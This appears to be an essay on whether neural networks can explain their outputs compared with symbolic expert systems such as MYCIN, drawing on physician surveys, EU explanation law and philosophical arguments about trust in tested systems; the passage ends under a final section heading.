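# Explanation in Symbolic AI and the Criticism That Neural Networks Cannot Explain Their Outputs

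## The criticism and the two kinds of AI it compares

Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) applies rules or logic to statements people can read. A neural network is a program that computes its output through layers of simple units, with connection strengths learned from data. Researchers have worked on both since the 1950s. After giving an answer, a symbolic program can list the rules it applied, while a network leaves a very long list of multiplications. Critics therefore argue that people should not trust neural networks with decisions that matter, such as a diagnosis, a loan or an attack in war.

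Symbolic AI dominated the field from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. The turn to neural networks came in 2012, when a University of Toronto team under Geoffrey Hinton used one to win a photo-recognition contest, as Mind Matters' *AI Is Not “One of Us”* (2024) recounts. The systems in wide use in 2026, including chatbots, are based on neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, traces today's general-purpose AI to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

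Written out, the criticism has four premises:

1. A system whose advice people act on should give them its reasons.
2. Symbolic systems can do so.
3. Neural networks cannot.
4. So people should not trust neural networks in high-stakes decisions.

Premise 4 is the conclusion, but it also assumes that a system that cannot give reasons does not deserve trust, however often it is right. Someone could accept premises 1 and 3 and still reply that a long record of correct outputs earns trust without reasons. Premise 2 does not affect whether the conclusion follows. It is there to rebut the excuse that nobody could build a machine that meets the demand in premise 1.

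### Rules and weights

In symbolic AI, a rule is a statement of the form "IF certain things hold, THEN conclude something further." An expert system is a symbolic program that gives advice in one field using rules its builders obtained from human experts. MYCIN, for example, was a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, which opens a 1984 book on the program, divides an expert system into two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to the case at hand.

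Suppose a bank's expert system for loans has two rules. IF the repayments would exceed 40 per cent of the applicant's income, THEN the burden is heavy. IF the burden is heavy and the applicant missed a payment in the past year, THEN refuse. An applicant earns £2,000 a month, would owe £900 a month, and missed a payment last spring. Since £900 is 45 per cent of £2,000, the first rule classes the burden as heavy, and the second rule then produces a refusal. Engineers call this forward chaining because the program moves from the data to the conclusion. In backward chaining, the program starts from the question of whether to refuse, works back through the rules to the facts it would need, and prompts the user for any that are missing. Either way, it can store and print a rule trace, which is a record of the rules it applied to reach the output.

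The bank could train a neural network instead. Each unit in a network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. Suppose one unit receives the repayment share, 0.45, the number of missed payments, 1, and the applicant's years in the same job, 3, and that its weights are 2, 0.5 and −0.3. Its sum is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.5. Many networks then apply a simple function to the sum, for example one that changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this unit would pass on 0.5. Other units compute different sums from the same inputs, and later layers repeat the process with the results. The last unit produces a score, and the bank refuses the application if the score is above some threshold.

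The weights of 2 and −0.3 came from training, not from anyone at the bank. Training repeatedly ran past loans through the network, compared the scores with what the borrowers went on to do, and adjusted the weights to reduce the errors. A loan officer could have argued with the 40 per cent rule before it went into the expert system, but had no comparable chance to argue with a weight.

Anyone with access to the network can print every number in it, but the printout doesn't help much. Preece (2018), in *Asking ‘Why’ in AI*, accepts that a trace of rules may or may not be informative, but considers the weights of a many-layered network "unlikely to be informative to anyone". A system is usually called opaque when people can inspect all of its steps and still not see why it gave its output.

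The two kinds of system are less sharply divided than the criticism suggests, because a model can be numerical and still be understandable. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts logistic regression among the models that a trained person can follow. Logistic regression is a statistical formula that gives each input, such as age, income or debts, a weight and combines them into one score, without any IF-THEN rules. A neural network with a single unit would be about as easy to read, but networks become opaque when their units are arranged in layers.

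### Advice and action

A decision-support system gives advice, and a person decides whether to act on it. Expert systems of the MYCIN type worked this way, and their builders also called them consultation systems. Other systems act by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "AI agents" for systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. In the bank, a decision-support system shows "refuse" to a loan officer, who may overrule it, while a system that acts by itself sends the refusal letter.

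This matters to premise 1 because it affects when people read the reasons. The officer can read them before the letter goes out and catch a mistake. If the program sends the letter, the applicant, an auditor or a judge reads the reasons only afterwards, too late to prevent a mistake.

Real cases often fall somewhere in between. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a dispute in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The operator made the decision, but it relied on an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The assessment was formally advice, but that does not settle how much room it left for a human decision.

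### Three things called explanation

People in this debate use "explanation" for at least three things, and the refused loan can illustrate all of them.

One kind of explanation is an account of how the system reached its output in a single case. The applicant learns that repayments at 45 per cent of income and a missed payment together led to the refusal. This account is correct only if it matches what happened in the program.

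Another is a justification, or grounds for thinking the refusal is right. The bank might show that a third of its past borrowers in the same position failed to repay. Those figures would support the refusal however the bank reached it, even by tossing a coin.

The remaining kind of explanation describes how the system behaves in general, for example that repayment share counts most, that missed payments count for a year, and that the applicant's postcode never counts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, compare this to explaining how gravity works or how to bake a cake, without referring to a particular falling object or cake. They add that people who ask for an explanation of a decision generally want the reasons for that one outcome. Górski calls an explanation of one case "local" and an account of the whole system "global".

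Arguments about AI go wrong when they confuse explaining why something is the case with giving evidence that it is, a distinction philosophers had drawn long before. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel separated two kinds of why-question. Someone who asks "Why do the planets move in ellipses?" assumes that they do and wants to know what accounts for it. Someone who asks why a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, as a forecaster has just announced, wants evidence that it will and does not assume the forecast is true. Hempel also held that a good explanation of why something is the case must give grounds for believing that it is.

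That link does not carry over to machines. A rule trace explains why the program printed "refuse". By Hempel's principle, it therefore gives excellent grounds for believing that the program printed "refuse", which was never in doubt. It gives grounds for believing that the applicant is a bad risk only if the rules are sound, and a trace looks the same whether they are sound or not. Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone actually made it.

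An accurate account of how a system reached a decision can even count against that decision. Górski imagines a rejected applicant who learns that being 55 years old contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection. This may describe the system perfectly, but it is useful to the applicant because it points to age discrimination and gives them evidence to take to court.

In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. The Court said that handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible to the person it affects. A company could therefore fully disclose how its system works in general and still owe the customer an explanation. Górski argues that the legal right to an explanation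 should also include a right to a legal justification, because technical accounts often give consumers nothing they can use.

### What the critics claim

*If AI's Don't Know What They're Doing*, the Mind Matters essay of February 2024, briefly states premise 3 in its second half. It says that neural networks "can't in general explain to their designers or users" why they made a given decision. The writer criticizes the whole approach and also denies that networks are on a path to general intelligence. The examples are a face-recognition system that identifies someone as a criminal and a self-driving car that classifies a cyclist as no problem. Because the car acts by itself, the second example extends premise 1 beyond systems that give advice.

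Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University who argues from the symbolic tradition, makes the much stronger claim in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that "no explanation can ever be obtained from [neural networks]". He argues that explaining a conclusion means running the inference in reverse to recover the parts that produced it, and that neural networks lack the symbols needed to do this.

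Because Saba's version of the criticism uses the word "ever", a single adequate explanation of a network's output would refute it, whereas the Mind Matters version, qualified by "in general", survives a good number of exceptions. Saba's claim therefore depends heavily on what Saba will accept as adequate. Saba will not accept a statement such as "your income was £30,000, and at £45,000 you would have had the loan", because it leaves the inside of the network unexamined. Yet the Court of Justice suggested that telling customers how far different data would have changed the result could be an appropriate way to inform them. Saba and the court differ here over what an explanation should provide, not over any fact about networks.

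Some proponents of symbolic AI don't go as far as premise 4. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, starting with explanation. They say the system should be able to give the reasoning behind any answer, and a user who keeps asking "why?" should eventually reach first principles and known sources. The paper presents Cyc, a large symbolic system of hand-entered knowledge that Doug Lenat built, as able to do this. Lenat and Marcus concede that people rarely hold one another to this standard, except in science and in important matters such as health care or finance. They also want to keep neural networks, and propose combining language models, the networks behind chatbots, with a symbolic reasoner.

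The complaint that people can't learn anything from a program that gets good results is also older than today's neural networks. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, named usefulness, high performance and transparency as the features that set expert systems apart from other AI programs, and contrasted them with statistical pattern-recognition programs. Buchanan granted that the statistical programs performed well on many important problems, but found "little illumination" in going back over their algebra.

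### What would count as evidence

Premise 1 is a claim about what ought to be, so experiments alone cannot settle it. It calls for moral and legal argument, informed by studies of how doctors, loan officers and commanders use the reasons they are given. Premise 2 can largely be checked against published records, because researchers described the old expert systems in detail. Readers can see what those programs printed and which of the three kinds of explanation it was.

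Premise 3 needs technical tests that compare a proposed explanation of a network's output with the computation that produced it. How convincing the explanation sounds is not evidence, because a plausible explanation may have nothing to do with the network's weights. Premise 4 needs studies of whether users who see a system's reasons rely on its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones more often than users who don't.

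A good result for one premise is easily mistaken for a result for another. Preece reports a scale for evaluating explanations that runs from tests with experts doing real tasks, through tests with lay people doing simplified tasks, to formal measures that involve no people. Most of the methods for explaining networks that Preece surveyed in 2018 had been tested only with formal measures. These measures may provide evidence about premise 3, but they can't show what a loan officer will do.

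The argument also requires "reasons" to mean the same thing throughout, which no experiment can check. Suppose a doctor wants grounds for believing a diagnosis. An expert system lists the rules it applied, and the doctor is then told that a neural network is untrustworthy because it has no such list. The doctor asked for a justification, but the comparison was about whether each machine can give an account of its process. If premise 1 requires a justification, a rule trace alone doesn't provide one, and the lack of a trace is a weaker objection to networks than it seems. If premise 1 requires an account of the process, the comparison is fair, but someone still has to explain how that account helps a person decide whether to act.

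## Why people who act on a system's advice want reasons

Gorry (1972) gave an early answer in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project*, after several years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology building programs to advise doctors. The main program stored a probability linking each symptom to each disease and revised its estimates as evidence came in. It also weighed the cost and risk of another test against the chance of choosing a better treatment. In test cases of acute kidney failure, with fifteen possible diseases, it matched the decisions of kidney specialists more than 90 per cent of the time.

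Gorry thought the tests had made the program look better than it was, because they used few diseases and defined them rigidly. Some of the program's failures were also worrying. Blood in the urine is an important sign in acute kidney failure, for example, but a patient with a catheter will generally have it whatever the underlying disease. The program took no account of this. Gorry could have patched that fault, but wondered how many more patches the program would need before doctors could use it. The specialists couldn't simply list what the program needed, because they could state only part of what they knew in advance. Much of the rest came out only when they noticed a mistake in Gorry's understanding or in the program.

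Gorry argued that if experts were to use and improve a program, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms that physicians understood. It had to identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that the expert could correct them. For example, if a program counted blood in the urine as evidence of kidney disease, a specialist who saw that step could reject it because the blood came from a catheter, but could not find the mistake from a probability alone.

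Gorry repeated the demand in a journal article, *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* (1973), which greatly influenced the group building MYCIN. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of their 1984 book, MYCIN's builders recall that they extended the demand from the experts who help build a system, whom Gorry had written about, to the doctors who would consult the finished product. The two cases differ considerably, because an expert's correction improves the program for every later patient, while an ordinary user corrects one decision and may know less about the disease than is built into the program.

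### Reasons for users and reasons for builders

The same chapter lists five overlapping purposes for an expert system's explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

Builders use a system's explanations for debugging. MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging command that displayed, in programming code, the rule the program was using. Its developers then saw that a doctor could use the same display if it were in English. Explanations also help both the builder and the user understand the system's knowledge, which the builder has to maintain and the user has to apply. Explanations that teach are meant for the user, though builders also had an interest in them because they expected people who learned something from a system to come back to it.

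Acceptance matters mostly to the system's builders, who have to convince potential users and their managers that its conclusions are reasonable. The chapter treats persuasion as important to users too. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand why a recommendation is appropriate, and sometimes they need persuading that it is.

Persuasion succeeds when the user agrees, but debugging requires somebody to find a fault. One explanation can serve both purposes as long as the system is right. Suppose, though, that the bank's program refuses a loan because of a missed payment that belongs to another customer with the same name. The loan officer can catch the mix-up if the explanation gives the date and account number of the missed payment. Saying that the applicant "resembles borrowers who later defaulted" may sound weightier, but it hides the mistake.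 A builder who judges explanations by how often users follow the advice will prefer the second wording.

The builders' account of why people would accept a system's advice has a similar weakness. They expected people who had watched the system reason sensibly through several test cases to trust its conclusions on new ones. That is reasonable if the new cases resemble the old ones, but a doctor who had watched Gorry's program handle ten patients without catheters would have learned nothing about how it would handle an eleventh who had one.

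### What doctors said they wanted

MYCIN's builders had assumed that doctors would want explanations, and later they asked some. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports how 146 physicians answered a questionnaire about computer systems that give medical advice. Eighty-five had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated doctors practising nearby. Teach and Shortliffe had mailed the questionnaire to 149 people in this second group, and 41 per cent replied.

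Each doctor rated 15 possible demands on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers converted the answers into scores from −2 to +2. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the scores spread around the average.

| A consultation system should... | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 | 0.80 |
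| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 | 1.18 |
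| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| respond to voice commands, without typing | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 | 1.34 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

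Explanation scored highest of the 15 demands, at 1.42, and the doctors disagreed about it less than about any other. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. These scores don't show that doctors cared more about reasons than about accuracy, because the accuracy item required perfection, which doctors don't expect of human colleagues either. None of the demands was for a system that is right as often as a good specialist. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless consider it clear that physicians will reject a system that "dogmatically offers advice", even one with impressive accuracy. They may have been right, but the doctors who answered their questionnaire never had to choose between accuracy and explanation.

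The sample is also a problem, because people who sign up for a computing course are unlikely to be typical doctors. Those who registered had more optimistic expectations of computers than the comparison group, but the researchers found no such difference on the 15 demands. That is only mildly reassuring, because 88 of the 149 people in the comparison group didn't reply, and the whole group came from the university where MYCIN's builders worked. Teach and Shortliffe write in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently, but it is safer to rely on their footnote, where they admit that they cannot generalize with certainty to the country's physicians.

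After the course, half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again. Their average score across all the demands had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, and the order of importance had not changed. The researchers took this as a sign that doctors were serious about their demands. But the 15 lecturers all did research on these systems, and participants may have learned from them what to ask for.

Even with a perfect sample, the researchers would have learned only what doctors say they want. Almost half of the respondents had no experience with computers, so they were describing a machine they had never used. A doctor can sincerely want explanations but never open one during a busy clinic, or read one and follow bad advice because of it.

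It is also unclear what the doctors thought they were asking for, since "explain their decisions" could mean describing the program's steps or giving grounds for believing the diagnosis. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but they don't comment on the shift from explaining to justifying and persuading.

### The right to an explanation in European law

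Doctors and loan officers use a system's advice. European law has mainly protected somebody else, namely the person whom the resulting decision affects.

The Austrian phone customer shows why such a person might want reasons. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, the customer's credit score was good. The company may have used wrong data, or its method may have counted something the customer would never have guessed. The customer could not dispute the refusal effectively without knowing which.

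An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by withholding "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do in practice. The Court of Justice required an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to such information.

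*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, interprets the judgment as requiring an explanation detailed enough for the customer to exercise other rights, above all the right to contest the decision. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski for the general principle that someone with a right to correct errors has to be able to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to be able to see which factors affected the decision.

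Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to more decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person concerned must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

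However, the right applies only to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. Most diagnostic software falls under a different annex, which covers regulated products, and the Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes. Article 86 therefore largely excludes medicine and war, the critics' favourite examples.

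Article 86's starting date is confusing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed much of the AI Act but not Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among those postponed, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. A company could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so nobody can invoke Article 86. A rejected applicant could answer that the legislators postponed three specific sections and left this article alone. They justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and a company hardly needs a technical standard to explain why it rejected someone. It is unclear which argument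 a court would accept.

### Whether testing can replace reasons

Doctors' wishes and Europeans' legal rights do not show that the demand for reasons is wise. Perhaps people should ask for test results instead.

The philosopher Alex London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that it is a mistake to give up accuracy for the sake of explanations, as long as somebody has properly tested the accurate system for the task. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. London thinks this is good medicine because the evidence shows that the drugs work. Doctors have also had convincing theories about treatments that careful trials later showed did little good.

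In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give the argument a more general basis in reliabilism, the philosophical view that people are entitled to a belief if a reliable process produced it, even if they can't say how the process works. Someone with good eyesight can know that there is a cup on the table without knowing any optics. Similarly, a doctor may believe a medical AI system's output if experts have checked the system, its results hold up under testing and it has a good record in use. Durán and Jongsma add that explanations do not remove the need for this trust, because a tool that explains an opaque system is also software that somebody has to trust.

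When a hospital is deciding whether to adopt a system, I think of no good reply available to the defenders of premise 1.

Only testing can show that one system diagnoses better than another. A hospital that chose the worse system because it gave good explanations would serve its patients badly.

A doctor treating a single patient needs to know whether the system's advice is right for that patient. Suppose tests show that a system is right in 95 cases out of 100. The doctor can't use that figure to identify the five patients the system has misjudged. The system's reasons are useful here only if they help the doctor tell good advice from bad. If the doctor always follows the advice, there will be five errors. If the reasons lead the doctor to correct three of those errors but also to overrule one correct output, three errors remain. If the doctor corrects the same three but overrules four correct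 outputs, the total rises to six.

London could reply that testers should measure the system's accuracy separately for patients with catheters and warn doctors if it is low. That would help, but someone has to think of catheters before they can test for them. Gorry's specialists could not list such exceptions in advance; they noticed them when they saw a mistake. A doctor who can see which facts the system relied on may notice an exception that no tester thought of.

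The comparison with drugs is also inexact. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it acts on the brain, but does know which diagnosis it treats and the grounds for diagnosing this patient with it. If a program supplies the diagnosis alone, the doctor doesn't know those grounds. Reasons are therefore more useful for finding an error in a single case, at least where the user has information the system lacks.

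Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They hold that a reliable output gives a doctor good grounds for belief, but that deciding what to do takes further thought. One of Gorry's patients had severe high blood pressure and a kidney inflammation that seldom occurs with it. The program made the correct diagnosis and chose the same treatment for the inflammation as the doctors, but it ignored the blood pressure, which the doctors also treated.

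### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people ask more of machines than of one another. Human decision-makers cannot inspect their own brains, and there is plenty of evidence that they misjudge what influenced them. Other people still accept their reasons, which describe in everyday terms what they believed and what they were trying to do. The paper argues that a machine's decisions should be explained at a similar level, and that regulators who insist on seeing the inner workings may be demanding too much.

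This is a good argument against demanding a printout of the weights, but it does not show that people can do without reasons. It rests on the premise that decision-makers should give reasons, and the only disagreement is about what kind.

An everyday reason still has to be connected to the decision. If a loan officer says a loan was refused because of a missed payment, the applicant can bring a bank statement showing that the payment went through. The officer then has to reconsider or give another reason, and a sudden change of reason looks suspicious. If a program produces a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal, the applicant can disprove it and still not get the loan.

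Loan officers can lie about their reasons or deceive themselves. Banks and courts tolerate this partly because they cannot rerun a human decision with one fact changed, as they can a program's. A single scoring program may also judge many people, so the same hidden fault harms everyone whose case triggers it. It therefore seems fair to hold the program to a somewhat higher standard. Test results cannot replace reasons when a customer contests a decision, because knowing that the system is right about 95 per cent of other customers does not help someone it has misjudged.

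MYCIN's builders thought that doctors had to understand a conclusion and its basis before they could accept responsibility for acting on it. Yet doctors take responsibility for prescribing lithium, whose mechanism remains uncertain, and for acting on laboratory results whose chemistry many of them could not explain. They need a justification for relying on the drug or the test, and a good record can provide one if they also know when the drug or test is likely to fail.

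That works as long as the doctor is free to disregard the system and can tell when to do so. If a hospital instead expected its doctors to follow the system but gave them nothing to check, they would take the blame for errors that only the people who built or tested it could have found. Either the doctors would need reasons for each output, or responsibility should move to those who approved the system.

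## Rule traces and justifications in expert systems

Premise 2 of the criticism is that symbolic systems can give people the reasons for their advice. MYCIN is the best program for checking this because its builders published its rules, its explanations and, eventually, its shortcomings. Doctors were meant to use it to identify the bacteria probably causing an infection and choose antibiotics. According to *Details of the Consultation System*, the original program had 200 rules.

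*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN turned those rules into explanations. They published an earlier version in 1977 as *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, and its title page lists four sponsors, three of which funded health research. The fourth was ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, so military money supported explainable AI almost from the start.

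### How MYCIN recorded its steps

Programmers built every MYCIN rule from a library of 60 parts called primitives. Each primitive came with an English template, a half-finished sentence with blanks to fill in. These are the conditions of Rule 009 in Lisp, MYCIN's programming language:

`($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))`

CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering. GRAM is the result of a Gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative. MORPH is the organism's shape, and a coccus is a round one. The rule's conclusion looks like this:

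`(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`

Once the blanks are filled in, the user reads that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes a common cause of meningitis.

A new MYCIN rule made from the standard parts needed no new explanatory text. The main alternative at the time was "canned text", explanations that a programmer wrote in advance for each part of the program. Swartout (1981) notes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a programmer can change the code without updating the canned text, so that the explanation no longer matches what the program does. MYCIN avoided this because it translated the same rules that it ran.

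The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conclusion would hold if the conditions were definitely true. MYCIN multiplied it by TALLY, the program's certainty about the conditions themselves, so a TALLY of 0.5 gave the conclusion a certainty of 0.4. Further evidence for the same conclusion raised its certainty by a fraction of the remaining distance to 1. In one published case, a doctor had tentatively identified an organism as *E. coli*, with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised this to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. The last increase, 0.19, was about 42 per cent of the remaining 0.45.

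Certainty factors resemble probabilities, but *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* describes them as coming from doctors' estimates of how far a piece of evidence tends to prove or disprove a hypothesis. Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's main developers, later set out the method's limitations with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, where they favour a similar-looking method with a firm basis in probability theory.

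To explain a whole consultation, MYCIN needed a record of which rules it had tried. It worked by backward chaining. When a rule depended on an unknown fact, MYCIN made finding that fact a new goal, and it asked the user if no rule could infer it.

MYCIN recorded its reasoning in a "history tree", with an entry for each goal. The entry showed which question MYCIN had asked or which rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. Each new goal appeared below the rule that required it.

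In the published example, MYCIN was trying to identify an organism. Rule 009 failed and Rule 003 succeeded, but Rule 003 needed the organism's category. To find the category MYCIN tried Rule 037, which depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could settle that, so MYCIN asked. (The published tree has Rule 009 failing on its first condition, the Gram stain. This looks like a slip, because the organism was gram-negative. It was rod-shaped, so the rule should have failed on its second.)

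### What WHY and HOW told the doctor

Question 15 in the consultation was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY. A bare "why" can mean many things, so MYCIN first printed its interpretation, roughly "Why is it important to determine this?" It then answered, based on Rule 037, that the information would help determine the organism's category. MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning it could grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

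When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN replied that it needed the category to find the organism's identity, and printed Rule 003. Under this rule, MYCIN would compare the organism with the members of the category and treat those that matched on certain properties as likely identities, with a certainty factor of 0.9.

Each line of these answers had a number, so the user could ask about any line. By typing HOW 1.3, the user asked how MYCIN had concluded that the organism was facultative. The answer was that Rule 027 had given 0.8 to "facultative" and 0.2 to "anaerobic", and MYCIN had accepted the first. By typing HOW 1.1, the user asked where it had got the fact that the organism was gram-negative. MYCIN answered "You said so" and cited question 11.

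WHY moved up the history tree towards the program's main goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence. Every series of questions ended at a rule or at something the user had typed, which helped users catch mistakes. A doctor who had misread the laboratory report at question 11 could notice the error, and a specialist who disagreed with the program's reasoning could trace the disagreement to Rule 027.

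After the consultation, users could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion. In one example, the user asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*. Only Rule 033 could have identified *Streptococcus*, and it required a round organism, but the one in this case was a rod. MYCIN's answer named the condition that had blocked the rule. It did not rerun the case with a different fact to see what would change, which the military program Debrief later did.

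All this is hard to fault as an account of how the program reached its output. Premise 2 is true of MYCIN for this kind of explanation.

But the builders wanted more than that. Scott and colleagues expected most questions about a consultation to be requests for "a justification of, or for the rationale behind, particular decisions". They thought printing the rules could be enough if the rules adequately showed why the program had acted. William Clancey, a member of the team, later examined whether they did.

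### What the rules left out

Clancey tried to reuse MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. The builders had assumed that rules obtained from experts would make sense to students. The best-known counterexample in Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight.

This rule exists because tetracycline binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the program did not mention bones or teeth. A user who typed WHY could see the rule, and by asking again could see the goal it served and then the goal above that. Further questions only led to other rules. None of the answers explained why a patient under eight should not be given tetracycline, which was what the user needed to know.

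Doctors need to know the reason for the rule to decide whether to break it. Suppose a child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline is the best treatment available. A doctor who knows that the rule protects the child's teeth can see that treating the infection matters more. Without knowing the reason, the doctor could not tell whether the harm from tetracycline would be minor or fatal.

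Clancey also recalls an outbreak of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* among people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally caught it. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. Someone who knew how the disease spread could work this out, but a program that linked the disease only to travel could not.

Some rules hardly need justifying. MYCIN had one by which a male patient is not pregnant, and it is enough to call this a fact about the world. Rules about causes need more, and Clancey used the "steroids rule", Rule 543, to show how much more. The rule applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It then treats *E. coli* and two other bacteria as possible causes. Clancey identified three kinds of knowledge behind it:

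- **Strategy:** a doctor should look for factors that widen the list of possible causes.
- **Structure:** taking steroids is one of several ways to become a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences, and such patients can get meningitis from unusual organisms.
- **Support:** steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

The rule itself links steroids to the bacteria and contains none of this.

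A correct trace could be very odd to read because the strategy was missing. Question 23 in another published consultation was whether a patient called J. Smith was a compromised host. The user typed WHY three times. According to MYCIN's replies, the answer was needed to determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, which would help determine whether the patient had received steroids, which would help identify the organism.

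Doctors would normally ask whether a patient takes steroids, or check the patient's records, rather than infer it this way. The two rules in the middle were probably there to save questions, because once the user answered "no" to the general question, MYCIN concluded with complete certainty that the patient had not had steroids and never asked about them. The trace showed each step correctly but didn't show that the rules were meant to save questions. It could still have been useful, because a doctor who had forgotten about a recent course of steroids could see that MYCIN had ruled them out based on one answer.

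MYCIN also printed all of a rule's conditions in the same way, although they did different jobs. Rule 535, about alcoholism, has five.

| Condition in Rule 535 | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The patient has meningitis | Limits when the rule applies |
| Evidence about the organism is only circumstantial | Limits when the rule applies |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Limits when the rule applies |
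| The patient is over 17 | Avoids asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Provides the medical evidence |

A student could easily mistake the age limit for a medical fact about meningitis. The rule's first three conditions also controlled the order of the program's work. MYCIN established that the patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial because the rule's author had listed the conditions in that order. This was a sensible strategy, but the program had no record of why the author chose it.

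Sometimes there was no strategy to record behind the order of MYCIN's questions. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. This often determined which question came first. In one consultation, MYCIN asked about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, ear infections and removal of the spleen before it asked, at question 39, about burns, which the patient had. It asked about alcohol before burns because one rule had a lower number than another, though a doctor following the questions might look for a line of thought behind them.

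The certainty factors could also mislead. Clancey found that in rules about causes they generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement about costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider a disease when choosing treatment. A dangerous infection could therefore get a higher number than the evidence alone would support, but that number would still appear in the trace as a degree of "suggestive evidence".

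### Rules that doctors could not justify

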